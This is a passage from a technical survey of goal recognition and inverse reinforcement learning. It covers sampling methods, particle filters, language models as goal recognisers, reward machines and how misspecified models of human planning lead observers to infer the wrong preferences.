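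Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which takes the average over chance outcomes before applying the exponential:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

V(s) = ln of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The ticket is now worth 0.1 on average, and the predicted probability of buying it falls to 0.29. Economists use the same formulas for an actor who has a new private whim at every step. The observer still has to solve for V again whenever the reward changes.

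In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid repeated planning. If the actor follows the rule above, the difference between the values of two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, an actor who steps right from the middle of the corridor 88 times out of 100, and left the other 12, must value the step right about ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or 2, more than the step left. The observer can therefore estimate the actor's choice probabilities from the record and treat them as a known policy. This turns the equations for V into S linear equations in S unknowns. The observer solves them once for each feature, which takes on the order of S³ steps by the usual method, and can then combine the solutions for any set of weights without planning again.

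The method needs a lot of data. On the 153-square grid with four moves, the observer has to estimate 612 probabilities. An action the actor never took has an estimated probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the observer would conclude that the action is infinitely bad, when it may only be rare.

Later methods use neural networks when there are too many states to list. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) alternates between small improvements to the reward and to a policy, and never plans to completion. Until the policy has adapted to the current reward, the program misjudges what an actor with that reward would do. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) fits Q directly to the recorded actions, then recovers the reward by subtracting γ times the expected value of the next state from Q. This avoids searching for a new policy after every change in the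 reward. But the recorded actions provide little information about Q in states the actor never visited, so the reward there may be badly wrong.

All these methods assume that the actor looks far ahead and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so an actor who consistently makes the same serious mistake will seem to want its result.

### Test plans from the same kind of planner

Programs generated the plans in the standard datasets for goal recognition. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that these programs all search forwards from the starting state, guided by estimates of the distance to the goal. The plans therefore share these planners' biases, even though a real actor might reach the same goal in another way. Even the suboptimal plans in Meneguzzi and colleagues' 2024 tests,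 which they treated as examples of bounded rationality, came from a standard planner that puts extra weight on its estimates.

Abdelwahed and colleagues instead used a planner to generate five plans for each goal. They removed some of the actions at random and tested the landmark method on all five. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions visible, the method identified the correct goal from only one of the five plans.

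They then measured the share of returned goals that were correct, and gave credit only if the program had solved a minimum number of the five versions:

| Actions visible | At least one version | At least three versions | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The landmark method is clearly unreliable when much of the plan is missing, but the table doesn't show that planner bias is the cause, because the five versions differ both in the plan and in which actions were missing. Removing different actions from a single plan five times would show how much of the decline comes from missing actions alone. When all the actions are visible, switching between plans makes almost no difference.

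Abdelwahed and colleagues compare their results with those on the old dataset, where the method was 85% accurate with 10% of the actions visible and 95% accurate with half visible. On the new dataset, the corresponding figures are 76% and 91% if the method has to solve all five versions, but 89% and 98% if it has to solve only one. Accuracy therefore falls only under the stricter standard. This measure of accuracy is generous, because it counts every wrong goal the program rejects as a correct answer. A program that returns a single wrong goal from a list of 20 still classifies 18 goals correctly and gets 90%.

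### Language models as goal recognisers

An observer can also ask a large language model which goal best fits the observed actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models without examples or special training. Each prompt contained the rules of the world, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a probability, name the most probable goal or goals, and then explain its answer.

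The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots on a dock. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are commercial models from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 was its most advanced model at the time of the tests. GPT-OSS-20B, also from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B are smaller models that anyone can download and run. In the table, accuracy is the share of problems where the answer included the correct goal. Precision also accounts for the number of goals in the answer, so a correct answer that names four goals scores a quarter.

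| Method | Accuracy, 10% visible | Accuracy, 100% visible | Precision, 10% visible | Precision, 100% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-OSS has the highest accuracy with 10% of the actions visible, but it returns 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for landmarks. With all the actions visible, it is about as accurate as landmarks and more precise. GPT-4o improves little with more evidence. On the dock problems, its accuracy falls from 36% with 10% of the actions visible to 25% with all of them. Qwen often returned an empty answer, so its scores are a poor measure of how well it can infer goals.

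Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge of the domains and fails to combine the observations. Its explanations support this, since they often mention evidence that isn't reflected in its probabilities. But GPT-4o also produced far fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than GPT-OSS, about 900 per problem compared with 6,800 to 11,200. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The prompt asked for probabilities before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had no chance to track the state of the world action by action. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

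They also haven't tested whether GPT-OSS would do as well if the blocks and trucks had meaningless names. Earlier studies found that language models became much worse at planning after such a change. If GPT-OSS also gets worse, it may depend on familiar words as well as on the rules in the prompt.

The hardness results also apply to language models. A model that produces a polynomial number of tokens does a polynomial amount of computation, so unless P = PSPACE, it must fail on some compactly described problems. Language models are also slow on easy problems. The landmark method took two to four seconds per problem on average, while GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and GPT-OSS, running on the researchers' own computer, took around two minutes.

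### Are the hard cases rare or missing?

The way researchers build these benchmarks keeps out many hard cases, so good scores don't show that hard cases are rare in practice. A planner has to write the plans, so the datasets can't include a problem that no available planner can solve. The room where 30 switches count in binary needs a plan of over a billion moves, whereas the plans in the larger problems that Pereira and colleagues added have between 5 and 83 actions. The 2024 dataset is even more selective, because its reference sets required a planner to solve every task for every candidate goal.

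The lists of goals are short as well, with between 6 and 20 candidates on average in the 2024 problems, many of them generated at random. The observer doesn't have to search through combinations of goals, which is what makes inference hard in the dinner party example. Randomly generated alternatives may also be easier to rule out than the goals a real observer would confuse.

Some of the problems are nevertheless difficult for exact methods. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method sometimes needed the full 20 minutes, and a method that generates 1,000 plans per problem ran out of time in every domain except the campus one. Estimates based on landmarks often identified the correct goal within a second on such problems. This is good evidence that fast estimates work on problems that planners can solve slowly, but not that they work on problems that planners can't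 solve at all.

Those problems can still matter even though actors have to plan too. If nobody can find a plan for a goal, an observer is unlikely to see anyone carry one out, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search goes further by modelling actors who plan only part of the way. But an actor may know a long plan without having searched for it, for instance because someone taught it to them. The cost-difference method also needs costs for all the candidate goals, including those the actor never planned for.

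Researchers could include such cases without a planner by scrambling a solved puzzle with a long series of moves and recording the moves in reverse. The record would show someone undoing the scramble from memory, and the researchers would know that person's goal even if no planner could find the shortest solution.

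## Considering fewer goals: sampling, proposals and trained recognisers

Landmarks and linear programs reduce the computation needed to score each candidate goal, but the observer still has to score all of them. When there are too many to score, the observer has to leave some out and may leave out the true one.

### A list without the true goal

Most goal recognition programs work from a short list of possible goals that someone wrote in advance. Suppose an observer watches a walker on a large open plaza, divided into a grid, where the walker can step north, south, east or west. The observer's list contains a café, five squares east and one north of the walker, and a bank, five squares east and one south. The walker wants to post a letter at a postbox four squares due north, which is not on the list. The observer uses the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1 and initially thinks the café and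 the bank are equally likely.

| Step north | P(step given café) | P(step given bank) | P(café) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The first step leads towards the café and away from the bank. The other three lead away from both, which should make the observer doubt that either is the goal. But Bayes' rule compares the listed goals only with each other, and the third and fourth steps are equally improbable under both. After four steps the walker is at the postbox, and the observer is 92% sure that the walker is going to the café.

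Low likelihoods can be a sign that the right goal is missing from the list. The whole path has a probability of only 0.00015 under the café. Someone who chose every step at random would take it with probability 1/256, or 0.0039, which is 26 times as high. Under the postbox, the path has a probability of 0.26. If the postbox were on the list and all goals had equal priors, its posterior would be 0.999.

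To guard against an incomplete list, the observer can add "something else" as a goal and model it as random steps, which adds little computation because it needs no planning. If "something else" has a prior of 0.1 and the café and the bank have 0.45 each, its posterior after four steps is 0.84. The observer then knows that the list is probably incomplete, but not which goal is missing. This safeguard fails if the missing goal is next to a listed one, because the steps of a walker heading for the shop beside the café also fit "café" very well.

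### Sampling reward functions

No list can contain every reward function, because there are infinitely many. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior over all rewards within some range and draw samples from the posterior. Their sampler is a Markov chain, a random walk in which each move depends only on the current position. It moves between reward vectors, which have one number per state, on a grid with spacing δ:

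1. Start from a random reward vector and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector on the grid at random.
3. Compute how probable the new vector is compared with the current one, given the prior and the observed actions.
4. If the new vector is more probable, move to it. If it is, say, a third as probable, move with probability 1/3 and otherwise stay.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each vector in proportion to its posterior probability. The observer never has to compute the sum over all rewards in Bayes' rule, because that sum cancels in step 3.

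Step 3 takes the most computation. The likelihood of an action depends on its Q-value, which depends on how well the actor could do afterwards, so each new reward vector requires a new plan. A chain of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 plans. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, avoids much of this work by keeping the optimal policy from one step to the next. While the policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards. The program computes them and checks whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's choice. If one does, the program revises the policy, which usually takes only a few rounds of improvement because the reward has changed so little. The reward vectors still have one entry per state, so the method can't handle the room with 30 light switches.

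A chain also has to run until its samples no longer depend on its starting point. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this takes on the order of N² × log(1/ε) steps for N states and error ε, if the prior is uniform and no reward is larger than a constant divided by N. The limit on rewards is more restrictive than it looks. On the 153-square grid with a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann parameter of 1 and rewards between −1/153 and 1/153, an actor choosing between two actions would pick the better one at most 53% of the time. Nearly random actions reveal little about the reward, so the posterior is nearly flat and easy to sample.

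The theorem doesn't cover the informative case, in which the actor usually chooses well. Ramachandran and Amir say that its condition is "not really a restriction", because multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But rescaling the rewards changes how reliably a noisy actor follows that policy. To describe the same actor with rewards N times smaller, the observer has to make the Boltzmann parameter N times larger, and the bound on the number of steps then grows exponentially with N.

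In experiments on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the samples was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method. The sampler can therefore be useful outside the theorem's conditions, but a chain can still get stuck around one group of rewards and miss another that fits equally well. Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012) found in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes* that a sampler for a similar problem needed an extra step to converge well.

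*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) avoids the planning by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. Finding the Q-values for a given reward requires planning, but recovering the reward from Q-values takes only the subtraction that IQ-Learn uses, which is Q minus γ times the expected value of the next state.

In the two-square corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the sampler proposes these Q-values:

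| Square | Action | Proposed Q | Value of the next square | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Cross | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Left | Stay | 8 | 9 | −0.1 |
| Right | Stay | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Right | Cross | 8 | 9 | −0.1 |

The value of a square is its highest Q. The sampler gets the likelihood from the Q column and the prior from the reward column, corrected for the change of variables. Because both are simple formulas, the sampler can compute the direction in which the posterior rises and use it to make longer moves that still have a good chance of being accepted.

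For worlds with too many states to list, Bajgar and colleagues replace the table of Q-values with an adjustable function. An observer who has only a record of behaviour can estimate the expected value of the next state from the single next state in that record. The method then needs neither planning nor a model of the world, but the observer can mistake an unlucky outcome for part of the actor's reward.

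### Following an actor who plans in stages

The samplers for rewards assume that the actor has worked out the best action in every state. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an actor that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. This is arguably more realistic, and it reduces the observer's work, because the observer has to plan only as far ahead as the actor does.

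The modelled actor draws a random search budget, which averages 38 states in the main experiments. It then searches for a route to the goal using a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that explores states in order of the cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining. When the budget runs out, the actor heads for the state it selected last, which is usually a promising one. It searches again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

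The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), is a particle filter. A particle is one complete hypothesis, here a goal together with the actor's plan so far, and it carries a weight. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a number of goals from the prior, and start a particle with an empty plan and a weight of 1 for each.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether a few particles now hold nearly all the weight. If so, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.
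3. Optionally, "rejuvenate" the particles. Some switch to a goal near the actor's current position, and others replan from around the time their predictions went wrong. A random test, like the one in PolicyWalk, decides whether to keep each change.
4. Move every particle forward one step. If its plan already says what to do, follow it. Otherwise, run the limited search and extend the plan.
5. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if the particle's prediction were right.
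6. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total to get the estimated posterior. Return to step 2.

Most steps need little planning because a particle runs a search in step 4 only if it has reached the end of its plan or encountered something unexpected.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four domains: a taxi carrying a passenger across a grid, a maze with locked doors and three gems, lettered blocks that spell one of five words, and attacks on a computer network. They compared it with what they call Bayesian IRL, a different method from Ramachandran and Amir's sampler. It computes a policy for every listed goal by repeatedly updating the values of states, then applies Bayes' rule exactly. A second version, the "oracle", was given the test paths in advance and updated only the states on them. The table shows the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after three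 quarters of the path, with the average time per step in brackets.

| Domain | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% (2.6 s) | 92% (0.2 s) | 86% (0.1 s) |
| Doors and gems | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 80% (7.0 s) |
| Block words | 5 | About 10⁵ | 91% (4.2 s) | 56% (64 s) | 96% (2.1 s) |
| Network attacks | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

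Bayesian IRL easily outperformed SIPS in the taxi domain, which has only 125 states. For the gems and the network attacks, it was no more accurate than blind guessing, because 250,000 updates were too few to compute useful policies. The oracle version was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains, so the failure comes from the amount of computation planning requires, not from how the method weighs the evidence. The running times are only roughly comparable, since the methods ran on different machines and in different programming languages. The number of states visited is a fairer measure. For the network attacks, SIPS visited about 13,000 states and Bayesian IRL visited 250,000.

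SIPS gives up some accuracy to run much faster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method that finds a new optimal plan for every goal at every step. After three quarters of the path, that method ranked the true goal first at least as often as SIPS in every domain, but it took about 12 times as long on the network attacks.

Some of that accuracy is lost when the true goal loses all its particles. In the doors domain, a particle whose predicted position is one square off gets about 1/3,000 the weight of one in the right place. Suppose that an early detour reduces the true goal to 1% of the total weight, and the program then draws 30 new particles independently. The probability that none of them has the true goal is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If none does, the true goal's estimated probability becomes zero, and without rejuvenation no later evidence can raise it.

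This probably happened in the tests, which left out rejuvenation because it was slow and hard to tune. On the network attacks with suboptimal actors, the true goal had an average probability of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.41, both halfway and three quarters of the way along the path. One would expect these figures if the true goal had a probability of 1 in four fifths of the runs and had been dropped entirely in the rest.

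Modelling limited planning helps when the actor's plan fails. In one maze, the actor needs more keys to get the blue gem but spends its only key on the first door in the way, which puts the gem out of reach. SIPS with rejuvenation correctly infers that the actor wanted the blue gem, because it models the actor's search as short, and a short search often leads to states that merely look close to the goal. The method based on optimal plans returns equal probabilities for all three gems, since no plan that fits the actor's behaviour reaches the blue one.

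In a pilot study, eight people (five, according to the supplement) judged the actor's goal at several points along ten paths through such mazes. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. The people's average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the oracle version of Bayesian IRL. This is only suggestive evidence that people reason this way, because there were few judges and the paths were chosen to show clear mistakes. When five people acted instead of judging, SIPS ranked their true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the word problems.

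### Letting cues suggest the goals

SIPS begins with particles for goals from a fixed list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* removes the list, and its program instead generates possible goals as it observes actions. It uses a version of the block-stacking game where the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks can spell. With 9 to 11 blocks, there are between 145 and 807 possible words.

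When the actor stacks some letters, a simple statistical model of spelling can complete them into words. This takes almost no time, but the guesses don't reflect most of the actor's actions. Suppose the actor has stacked I on N on K, and the model's guess is "pink". The actor then puts T on top of P. Adding P is still a natural way to complete "ink", but someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the letter they needed next.

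The program catches this by inverse planning. At each step it proposes N new words, works out how well each explains all the actions so far, and gives it the weight

prior × likelihood of the actions ÷ probability of proposing the word.

The division stops words from gaining weight just because they come to mind easily. The program then updates the words it already had and keeps at most N from the combined set.

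A hundred people played the same game, with 50 assigned to each of the 16 scenarios. At several points they typed in as many guesses as they liked. The fit to people in the table measures overlap, from 0 for no shared guesses to 1 for identical distributions. The figure for people compares one half of the participants with the other.

| Observer | Overlap with people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
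|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.14 | – |
| Inverse planning for every word | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Proposals with inverse planning, N = 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Proposals with inverse planning, N = 20 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Proposals alone, N = 2 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.0004 |

The combined method matches people's guesses best when it uses only two particles, which suggests that people consider few goals at a time. It outperforms the other methods most clearly in scenarios like the one with "pink", where its overlap with people's guesses is 0.39, compared with 0.31 for considering every word and about 0.33 for proposals alone. But none of the methods matches people nearly as well as people match each other, partly because ordinary word frequencies poorly predict what people guess in word games.

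Two things may explain why 20 particles beat inverse planning over every word. If the model of the actor were exactly right, considering more words could only improve the inference, but the researchers designed the scenarios by hand, so the word frequencies in the prior may not match them. The score also rewards overconfidence. An observer who thinks one word has a 60% chance and another 40% scores 0.52 on average by reporting those probabilities, and 0.60 by claiming to be certain of the first.

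A goal that is never proposed gets no weight, however well it fits. In one scenario the word is "chump", and the early moves also fit "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the program with two particles didn't propose it until then either. The method that considers every word gave it a substantial probability earlier. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the true word, two proposals at each of six steps miss it 89% of the time, and 50 per step miss it 5% of the time. Dividing by the proposal probability doesn't help, because it corrects the weights of only the words that are proposed.

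The difficulty therefore lies in generating good proposals. In the block game, anyone who reads English can use half a word to guess which letters are likely to complete it. At the dinner party, the only clue to the other guests is the record of who has met whom, so proposing valid guest lists is as hard as finding cliques.

### Language models as translators and proposers

Inverse planning needs a formal description of the world, which people rarely have. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to write one. Its scenarios describe a game show in which Alice tries to reach one of three trophies, some behind locked doors. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code for the layout, the rules or Alice's actions. NIPE then uses an ordinary A* planner to find the best plan for reaching each trophy, and applies Bayes'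 rule to infer from Alice's actions how likely each trophy is to be her goal.

The language model doesn't propose any goals here, since the text names all three trophies. Across 18 scenarios, the engine's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with participants' average ratings. When Ying and colleagues asked language models for the ratings directly, the correlation was 0.66 for GPT-4 and only 0.10 for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 had worked well as the engine's translator.

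Translation can also introduce errors. The engine rejects code that doesn't run or fails certain checks, but a wrong rule can still pass. If the translator writes that red keys open red doors when the text says they don't, the planner will compute correct costs for the wrong game, and the answer may look just as certain as it would with the right rule.

Later systems use the language model for more of the inference. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model choose which beliefs and goals to consider, suggest possible values for them and estimate the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. In thought-tracing (Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what someone in a story is thinking and reweights them as the story goes on, much like a particle filter. These methods can handle everyday situations for which nobody has written down the rules. But when a language model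 also supplies the likelihoods, no planner checks whether a suggested goal really makes the actions sensible. The model's proposals may also favour goals that people often write about, so an unusual goal can be missed, as "chump" was.

### Networks trained to output the goal

A neural network can also learn to identify goals from many examples of behaviour labelled with the true goal, often generated by a planner. Nearly all the computation then happens during training, and recognising a goal afterwards requires no planning or search. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on simulated actors in small grid worlds to predict what a new actor would do next and which object it would take. GRNet (Chiari and colleagues, 2023) estimates from a sequence of actions how likely each fact is to be part of the goal. It needs a separately trained network for each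 planning domain.

Long training doesn't get around the hardness results. Suppose that for every size of dinner party, someone could train a network of polynomial size that always found a valid guest list if there was one. Then networks of polynomial size could solve every problem in NP, however long they took to train. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, and few theorists believe that it does. If it doesn't collapse, a trained network must either make mistakes on some inputs or grow faster than any polynomial as the parties get larger.

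In practice, it matters more whether new cases resemble the training examples. For example, a network trained only on mazes with solid walls has had no chance to learn that, when the wall has a gap, taking the long way round is evidence against goal B. A planner accounts for the gap as soon as it is on the map.

Even a network that does well on familiar tests may fail when a rule is unfamiliar. The language models that rated the trophies directly give a small illustration of this, although nobody had trained them specifically to recognise goals. In scenarios where a key opened only doors of a different colour, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated negatively with people's, as if keys still had to match their doors, and GPT-4's correlation was near zero. Both did better when the colours matched. These models date from early 2023 and had to answer without reasoning first, so the result is weak evidence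 about newer ones, but the newer models that Gusmão and colleagues tested were also uneven.

### Ruling out structured rewards with a SAT solver

An observer can avoid relying on luck or familiarity by restricting the form of the reward and then searching the whole restricted class. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does this for reward machines, which are small diagrams of nodes and arrows that track progress through a task. For a guard who must patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order, the machine needs four nodes, one for each room that can come next. Entering the right room moves the machine to the next node, and the reward depends on the node and the room.

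With four nodes and four rooms, the machine has 16 arrows, each of which can lead to any of the four nodes, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible machines before rewards are assigned. The observer can rule out most of them many at a time. If the guard behaves differently in the same spot after visiting A than after visiting A and then B, the two histories must lead to different nodes. Each such pair of histories becomes a condition on 64 true/false variables, one for each possible destination of each arrow. A SAT solver searches for a machine that meets all the conditions, starting with one node and adding more until it finds one. Standard IRL then infers the rewards.

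In the patrol example, the observer had the guard's policy for all histories of up to six rooms. This produced 168,341 conditions, and the solver took about seven seconds. When the observer also knew that staying in a room never changes the task, the solver needed only 7,264 conditions and took 0.8 seconds. Six machines remained, all of them the true machine with its nodes in different orders. Finding a machine with a SAT solver is hard in the worst case, so these times are encouraging, but all the test machines were tiny.

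Shehab and colleagues also prove that the method always finds a machine that produces the same behaviour if the observer sees the policy for long enough histories. The guarantee requires a length equal to the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes the observer allows. For 16 positions and four nodes, this is 256 steps, and there could be up to 4²⁵⁶, or about 10¹⁵⁴, histories of that length. Observing the policy for all of them is impractical, although six steps were enough here. The guarantee also assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of every action after every history. With a limited number of recordings, chance differences between histories could look like different nodes.

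Behaviour can also fail to reveal important distinctions within a goal. In one block-stacking task, a robot earns a reward of 1 forever if it builds two towers in order, but if it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. The search found more than 1,000 four-node machines that fit the robot's behaviour. It also found a three-node machine that merges the success and failure nodes.

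## What the shortcuts give up when the actor is human

To infer goals by inverting a planner, an observer has to assume something about how people plan. In most tests so far, a program produced the behaviour, so the assumption was close to the truth. But people lock themselves out, misspell words and give up early. If the model doesn't allow for such mistakes, the observer can explain them only by the person's goal, and so gets the goal wrong. Researchers call this mismatch between the model and how people actually plan "misspecification".

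### A snack, a meal and a short look ahead

A woman stands between two one-way corridors. A snack worth 1 to her is one step down the left corridor, and a meal worth 3 is three steps down the right one. Walking doesn't reduce the value of either, but she can have only one because she can't turn back. She plans only two steps ahead, so she values going left at 1 and going right at 0. She otherwise follows the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, so she goes left with probability e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73.

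The observer knows where the food is and considers two hypotheses about which she prefers. One has the true values (snack 1, meal 3), and the other swaps them. Under the observer's assumption that she plans all the way to the food and doesn't mind waiting, she would go left with probability 0.12 if she preferred the meal and 0.88 if she preferred the snack. With equal priors, one trip to the left makes the observer 88% sure that she prefers the snack.

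More evidence makes this worse. If she takes the snack on seven trips out of ten, about her usual rate, the observer becomes 99.97% sure. An observer who could assign any values and had a very long record would conclude that the snack is worth ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 1 more than the meal, when it is actually worth 2 less. The error is 3, the full value of the meal, because she chose as if the right-hand corridor were empty.

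### Inferring the look-ahead as well

Now suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she looks two steps ahead or all the way. There are four hypotheses instead of two:

| She prefers | She looks ahead | P(goes left) |
|---|---|---|
| Meal | All the way | 0.12 |
| Snack | All the way | 0.88 |
| Meal | Two steps | 0.73 |
| Snack | Two steps | 0.95 |

After one snack, the probability that she prefers snacks is 0.68 instead of 0.88. After the ten trips it is only 0.26, because choosing snacks on seven of the ten trips fits a short-sighted meal lover better than any other type of person in the table.

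This recovery depends on knowing that the two values are 1 and 3. A far-sighted person who values the snack at 1 more than the meal also takes the snack 73% of the time. An observer who allows for that possibility can't tell the two people apart, no matter how many trips to this junction they watch.

Changing the junction can help an observer distinguish preference from short-sightedness. If the meal is only two steps away, the short-sighted woman sees it and goes right with probability 0.88. Suppose an observer sees one trip to the left with the meal at three steps, and one to the right with the meal at two. An observer who assumes full planning returns to a 50% probability that she prefers the meal, because the two trips cancel out. One who allows for both depths gives a probability of 0.77 that she prefers the meal and 0.78 that she looks only two steps ahead. But a woman who looks all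 the way ahead and halves the value of food for every step of delay would also tend to make these two choices. To her, the meal is worth 0.75 snacks at three steps and 1.5 at two. A sign reading "meal this way" would distinguish the two women, because only the short-sighted one would change her mind.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The observer infers both the actor's reward and the actor's budget, which is how long the actor runs a planning algorithm before acting. Twenty goals and ten search depths make 200 combinations, but a ten-step search also produces the results for depths one to nine along the way, so one search per goal gives the predictions for all ten depths. This works for anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer ready whenever they stop. The deepest search still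 takes as much computation as before, and the saving applies only to depth. If the observer is also unsure which rule of thumb guides the search, each possible rule needs its own searches.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on five simulated actors that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered the five depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the actors' next moves. A Boltzmann model with a fitted noise level predicted 20% and did not clearly distinguish the actors. A blind guess among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The actors also followed the same model that the method fits, so the test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how well it works on people. To study people, they used chess games and 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out. They report that the method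 matches or beats Boltzmann models on these data, and that the inferred budgets rise and fall with players' skill. Because everyone in chess wants to win, the chess games test how well the method predicts moves, but not whether it can infer goals.

The ambiguity at the junction is an instance of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer generally can't infer both a person's reward and how that person's behaviour depends on it, even with a bias towards simple explanations. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that the observer must either assume how behaviour depends on reward or learn it from other data. It learns this by supervised learning, which needs examples where someone already knows the reward.

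People also change, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allow for human error assume that the person's policy stays fixed. If the woman takes ten snacks, discovers the meal and then takes ten meals, a fixed Boltzmann model with full planning averages the two periods and implies that she is indifferent between snacks and meals.

### Which wrong models are harmless

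In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify which mismatches do no damage when the observer has unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
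|---|---|---|
| The actor is optimal | None | None |
| The actor is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the actor takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| The actor maximises causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong level of randomness |

Carelessness is therefore fairly harmless. Someone who slips often, in whatever pattern, still reveals what is best for them as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. Systematic error does more harm because it can make a worse action the most frequent choice, as it does for the woman at the junction.

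A wrong β is harmless when the observer is free to infer rewards of any size, because it only rescales them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for actors who maximise entropy, in which the observer infers the true reward multiplied by the actual β and divided by the assumed one. An observer who assumes 1 when the truth is 2 infers rewards that are twice as large but in the same order. With a fixed list of goals and known step costs, the rewards can't be rescaled, so a wrong β makes the observer too confident or not confident enough. In the seven-square corridor, halving β weakened the evidence for goal B but left B ahead.

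Errors in the discount factor, or in where actions are assumed to lead, void the guarantee for all three models. Skalse and Abate first proved this for exact agreement and supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that it may not. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). However small the error in the discount factor, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards after standardisation.

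A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can have a large effect. Suppose the observer assumes a factor of 0.9 and has found a reward that fits. A second reward adds 900 for entering a certain square, subtracts 100 for each step spent waiting there, and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. Discounted by one step, the 1,000 becomes 900, so a visit adds nothing overall and the second reward fits exactly as well as the first. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.89, the penalty for leaving becomes 890, and every visit gains her 10, which is more than the value of three meals. A robot that served her with this reward would keep sending her to the square.

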